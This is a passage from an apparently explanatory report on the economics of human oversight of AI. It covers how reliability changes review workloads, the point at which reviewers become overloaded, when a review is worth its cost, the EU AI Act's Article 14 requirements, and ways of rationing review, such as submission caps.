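| 2 times | a tenth | doubled | 0.4 times |

For urgent requests, the number of people on duty grows somewhat more slowly than the workload, because a larger team needs proportionally less spare capacity.

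### Why reliability raises volume

One reason is price. Suppose an AI service costs $1 per case to run, including 80 cents for human review. Cutting the review rate to a quarter of its current level lowers the cost to 40 cents. If the price falls by the same factor of 2.5, customers will buy 2.5 times as many cases if the elasticity of demand is 1, and 2.5² = 6.25 times as many if it is 2.

| Elasticity of demand | Number of cases | Total review work |
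|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.4 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 0.6 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times | about the same |
| 2 | 6.25 times | 1.6 times |

Review work grows only if the elasticity is above about 1.5. If review made up just 20 cents of the original dollar, the elasticity would have to be above 8.5, far higher than for most products. Cheaper review alone will therefore rarely keep all the reviewers busy, although the rest of the service may be getting cheaper too. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas also treats elasticity as one of two things that decide whether automation adds or removes jobs in an occupation, the other being how many different tasks the job involves.

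Greater reliability also makes possible some uses of AI that weren't possible before at any price. A taxi company can't send out empty cars until they can drive safely enough on their own, and it needs no remote assistants until then. Greater reliability therefore creates the first overseer jobs in a new use of AI.

People also give more reliable systems harder work. In the earlier calculation for coding agents, making a task ten times longer raised its failure rate about tenfold, which cancels the gain from an extra nine of reliability. A team that gives a better agent week-long tasks instead of half-day ones may see as many failures per task as before, and each result takes longer to check.

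Average handling time can also rise because AI tends to learn the easy cases first. Suppose that of every 100 requests for help, 90 take half a minute each and ten take five minutes each, for a total of 95 minutes. If the system learns to handle the 90 easy ones, the number of requests falls from 100 to ten, but the work falls only from 95 minutes to 50.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect a similar difficulty as agents spread to new fields. Agents do best in software partly because programs can check their output and errors show up quickly. But in law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the result. An hour of AI work in such a field may need more review than an hour of AI coding, and by higher-paid people.

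### When load outgrows the reviewers

Naito argues that in some fields, hiring and training reviewers can only postpone the point at which they are overwhelmed. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the time each takes to review properly, and C the reviewers' available time. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

When the load is larger than that, reviewers have to skip items or hurry. Naito cites a study of American patent examiners, who get less time per application after some promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

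Suppose capacity is fixed at s times the starting load, and the load grows by a fraction g every year. It reaches capacity after t years, where

(1 + g)ᵗ = s

t = ln s ÷ ln(1 + g)

An office that is using half its capacity has s = 2. If its load grows by 30% a year, the load will reach capacity in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 = 2.6 years. Each doubling of the number of reviewers adds only another 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original staff every year helps a little, extending the 2.6 years to 3.9. But halving the growth rate to 15% would give the office five years without any hiring. Naito therefore recommends slowing the growth of the load rather than adding reviewers.

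Naito gives several signs that AI is increasing submissions. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total. Mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 33.5% higher in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background.

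These figures show that load can jump, but not that it will keep growing at the same rate. The patent figure covers one month, and the increase among researchers happens once, when they adopt the tools. Growth of 30% a year for 20 years would multiply the load by 190, and it is hard to imagine patent offices receiving 190 times as many applications when each one requires a fee. Naito treats the growth rates as assumptions and acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that items take longer to review each year.

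The assumption that every item needs review matters even more. It is plausible for a patent office, which has to rule on every application however well AI drafted it. Naito divides the work on an item into identifying what kind of statement it contains, judging whether the statement is right, and acting on the result. More accurate AI mainly reduces the judging, partly because reviewers become less careful. More accurate AI can also leave more errors in total. In one of Naito's examples, an agency improves its screening and makes half as many mistakes per application, but AI brings it three times as many applications, so it approves 50% more harmful ones than before.

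If people only need to see the cases a system flags, a more reliable system reduces their workload. Cutting requests for help to a tenth offsets ln 10 ÷ ln 1.3 = 8.8 years of 30% annual growth. If the system gains another nine of reliability more often than every 8.8 years, the workload falls despite the growth. Karpathy's two or three nines in about five years at Tesla would easily be fast enough, if requests for help fell at the same pace.

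### Driving, moderation and code

Naito limits the argument to fields where errors can do severe harm, no machine can check the result, a person or organization is accountable, and anyone can submit. The argument doesn't cover AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's own staff, for example, because the number of patients limits the volume of diagnoses. The three main cases in this reference meet these conditions to different degrees.

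Driving fits Naito's model least, since people want to travel only so far and the company decides how many cars to run. But driverless fleets are still far from meeting the demand for travel. By the earlier estimate, Waymo had one remote agent for every 17 cars on the road in early 2026. At that ratio, the 25 million vehicles on American roads in Goodall's busiest hour would need about 1.5 million agents on duty. If each car needed help a hundredth as often, the same vehicles would need about 15,000. The number of remote agents will therefore probably grow while fleets expand, even as each agent covers more cars. Once fleets stop expanding, further improvements should reduce the number of agents.

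Nothing similar limits the number of posts, especially now that AI can write them. But platforms don't have to review most posts, and many mistakes do little harm or lead to an appeal. TikTok's number of moderators for the EU fell while its number of users grew. The number of moderators depends largely on what a company is willing to spend and what the law requires, so it can fall even when errors are increasing.

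Code comes closest to Naito's model, because agents can produce as many changes as a company will pay for and many of their errors are silent. In the earlier example of a team with six reviewers, the agents' defect rate halved but they made twice as many changes, so the reviewers had twice as much to read. A company can still slow its agents down or stop reading routine changes. An open-source project that accepts changes from anyone has less control, and it fits Naito's conditions well when its software is important enough.

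### Who gets paid to check?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also expect checking to become the limit, but because of its cost. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power grows. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

cost of checking = wage × time until the truth is known ÷ experience

The time it takes to learn whether a result is right ranges from milliseconds, for a program that won't compile, to years, for an investment. A longer wait adds to the burden of oversight even if the check itself is short, because the person who approves the result remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience reduces this burden by helping people predict the outcome.

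A firm checks a result only if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. Firms use supervised AI for work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check. When work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, they have a reason to use AI unsupervised, and Catalini and colleagues expect this category of work to grow.

They predict that expert reviewers' pay will rise, but they don't predict that the number of reviewers will keep up with the AI's output. Firms will hire reviewers where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defense, and will have them check samples of the output rather than all of it. Where no one makes a firm pay for its mistakes, it will hire few reviewers or none. Better experts may not make checking cheaper. A reviewer who works twice as fast as a colleague but earns three times as much costs 50% more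 per check.

The model also predicts a shortage of new experts. People gain experience from doing the work or from deliberate practice, and lose it over time, so that in the long run

experience = (hands-on work + practice) ÷ rate of loss

If AI takes over half of the hands-on work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves. At the same wage, each check then costs twice as much. This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula leaves out what people learn from checking. A reviewer who finds out which approved cases went wrong gets some of the experience that a beginner used to get from doing the work.

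As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Most of the decline was in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. This finding fits the prediction about training, but it concerns beginners' jobs, not the pay or number of reviewers, and a shortage of experts would take years to appear.

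### Weak links and backups

Another theory is that the work AI can't do becomes more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If every step of a process has to succeed, the probability of overall success is the product of the steps' probabilities of success. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor, who wrote in 2015 that making some steps more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

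Suppose AI does two steps of a job and a person does the third. If the AI gets each of its steps right 80% of the time, raising the person's accuracy from 90% to 95% adds 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.2 percentage points to the job's success rate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 4.9 points, so an employer would have reason to pay about 50% more for it.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands some steps to a machine has more time for the others and can do them better. In their model, workers' income can therefore rise when AI takes over part of a job. They conclude that the usual forecasts, which add up the tasks AI can do, overstate how many people it will displace.

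This applies to only some kinds of oversight. A remote assistant who answers a query from a self-driving car performs a step that the trip depends on, so a good answer is worth more when everything else works. Someone who reviews output for silent errors is a backup for the AI's step. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors adds 12 percentage points to the success rate of an AI that is right 80% of the time, but only 0.6 of a point for one that is right 99% of the time. More reliable AI therefore makes that reviewer's work less valuable unless the volume of output or the harm from each error rises.

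Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a firm may save money by giving AI a step that people do better, if AI already does the steps around it and can then do the whole run without a break. In their data on current AI use, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones, which is consistent with this finding. A human approval in the middle of an automated process is therefore more likely to disappear than the O-ring theory alone would suggest.

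Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of an accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping. The remaining problems need more expertise, so fewer people qualify, and pay can rise while employment falls. If technology instead takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise as pay falls. Gans also points out that demand may grow when a service gets cheaper or better, as happened with banking after cash machines spread.

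For overseers, this suggests that if AI learns the easy cases first, the remaining jobs will be fewer but better paid, at least until the volume of work grows enough to make up for the lost jobs. There is little direct evidence yet. Staffing changes are mixed, as TikTok has cut moderators while Pony.ai has been training remote operators for its growing fleet, and these staff counts don't include pay.

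### When is a review worth its cost?

A review is worth paying for if

error rate × catch rate × loss prevented > cost of review

This is Chow's rule with an allowance for the errors that a reviewer misses. The error rate should be the one that remains after any machine checks, and the cost should include whatever it takes to keep the reviewer alert. For a review that costs $30 and catches 60% of errors, the rule gives:

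| Error rate | Smallest loss per error that justifies review |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 million |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, raises the smallest loss worth preventing tenfold. A whole class of cases can therefore suddenly stop being worth reviewing. If every error in a class costs about $20,000, it makes sense to review every case at an error rate of 1 in 100 and none at 1 in 1,000. Review ends first where errors do the least harm, so more reliable AI can greatly reduce the number of overseers in ordinary work.

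Review can be worthwhile even when errors are extremely rare, if a single error can cause a severe loss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two cases in which one faulty software change did this kind of damage. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppose an hour spent reviewing a change costs $100 and would catch a fault like Knight Capital's 60% of the time. Review is then worth the money if more than one change in 2.8 million has such a fault. Even if reviewers caught only 10% of faults this rare, review would pay for itself at one in 460,000.

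No operator could easily show that its error rate was below that level. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one change in 2.8 million is faulty would take more than eight million changes in a row without such a fault. When an error could do that much damage, an operator won't know whether its AI is reliable enough when it has to decide whether to stop reviewing.

The loss prevented also depends on whether someone can stop or undo the damage. If a company installs an update on 1% of its customers' computers first and a fault shows up there, the loss may be only about 1% as large, which reduces the benefit of reviewing the update beforehand by the same proportion. A limited release doesn't help when an action can't be undone even the first time. The rule also compares averages, which makes sense for a company that can absorb an occasional loss, but not for one that a single error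 could bankrupt. Many people would object to weighing deaths against the cost of review.

A company may also count only the part of the loss it has to pay for. If it pays for a tenth of the harm, it will stop reviewing at an error rate ten times higher than would be best for everyone. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect liability and insurance rules to increase checking. Those rules may affect the number of overseers more than a further tenfold cut in the error rate does.

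The number of overseers is unlikely to fall to zero, even with very reliable AI. Some errors are too harmful to leave unchecked, someone has to be available to handle urgent requests, and auditors have to check random samples. The law also sets a minimum in some fields.

### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. Overseers must be able to understand the system and override it, and they should know that people tend to rely too much on AI.

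The requirement doesn't apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

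Article 14 doesn't specify how many overseers a system needs, how many cases one person may handle or how long a review should take. It sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, no one may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can waive this rule where it would be disproportionate.

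Two people have to confirm each identification, so at five minutes per check, 1,000 identifications a day would need about 167 hours of work, or about 33 reviewers who each spend five hours a day on it. A more accurate system would reduce that number only by producing fewer false matches, because every correct match would still need both checks.

For all other high-risk systems, the operator can decide how much staff time is enough. Naito objects that such laws specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with growing volume. China's former minimum of one remote operator for every three driverless taxis had the opposite weakness, because it didn't let staffing fall as the cars improved. A rule could instead let operators reduce staff when it is safe, but require them to measure the share of errors their reviewers catch and to add staff or reduce volume when that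 share falls too low.

### Ways to ration review

When there are more cases than people have time to review, someone has to choose which ones they see. Many operators sort cases by risk. Under the break-even rule, reviewers should start with the cases where an hour of work prevents the greatest loss.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors in two kinds of case. In the first, the AI errs once in 100 cases, each error costs $1,000 and a review takes three minutes. In the second, it errs once in 10,000 cases, each error costs $2 million and a review takes half an hour. An hour of review prevents an average of $120 in losses for the first kind and $240 for the second. Reviewers should therefore prioritize the second kind, even though the AI errs a hundred times less often there.

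Sorting cases by risk works badly for very rare situations, because nobody knows their error rates or which of them are dangerous. Operators therefore still need to audit a random sample of the cases they rate as safe.

Limiting each reviewer's workload protects the quality of the reviews that take place. Naito proposes that an institution compare its reviewers' workloads with their error rates and set the limit below the point where errors begin to rise. For example, it might cap its reviewers' combined time on reviews at 100 hours a week and delay any reviews that would exceed the cap.

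A workload limit replaces hurried reviews, which outsiders can't see, with a visible queue, but it doesn't shorten that queue. If an office is already at capacity and its load grows by 30% a year, after ten years it can review only 7% of what arrives. A limit is also useless when a car has stopped in a traffic lane, where the operator has to add staff or take cars off the road.

Caps on submissions reduce the amount of work to review. In 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. People can respond by putting more into each submission, so patent offices also charge for length. The European Patent Office charges for every claim after the fifteenth and every page after the thirty-fifth. After it introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. Strict limits may also face legal challenges. The US patent office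 adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 but withdrew the limit in 2009 after a court challenge.

Naito suggests combining a cap with a score that multiplies several measures of size, such as claims, pages and references, so that applicants can't shift the work from one measure to another. Applicants who exceed the limits would have to spend their own time on each extra submission, such as by waiting for hours at an office that checks their identity. Naito includes the waiting example only to show that such a scheme is possible, and acknowledges that it would be hardest on people with disabilities and those who live far away.

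In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the combination postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. This advantage largely disappeared if people learned to get around the score within about six years. The cap on submissions was more dependable than the score. If the time per item didn't grow, a cap alone prevented overload for all 30 simulated years.

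Caps are harder to justify for courts, since people have a right to bring a case. They are easiest to apply when one organization controls all the agents that produce the work. Reid and colleagues note that an organization loses that control when its agents deal with those of other organizations, whose output it can't limit. Within a company, managers can cap the work without a score or waiting room. In the earlier example, the six developers could properly read 32 of the 60 changes their agents made each day. Their company could limit the agents to 32 changes a day if it were willing to give up the other 28.
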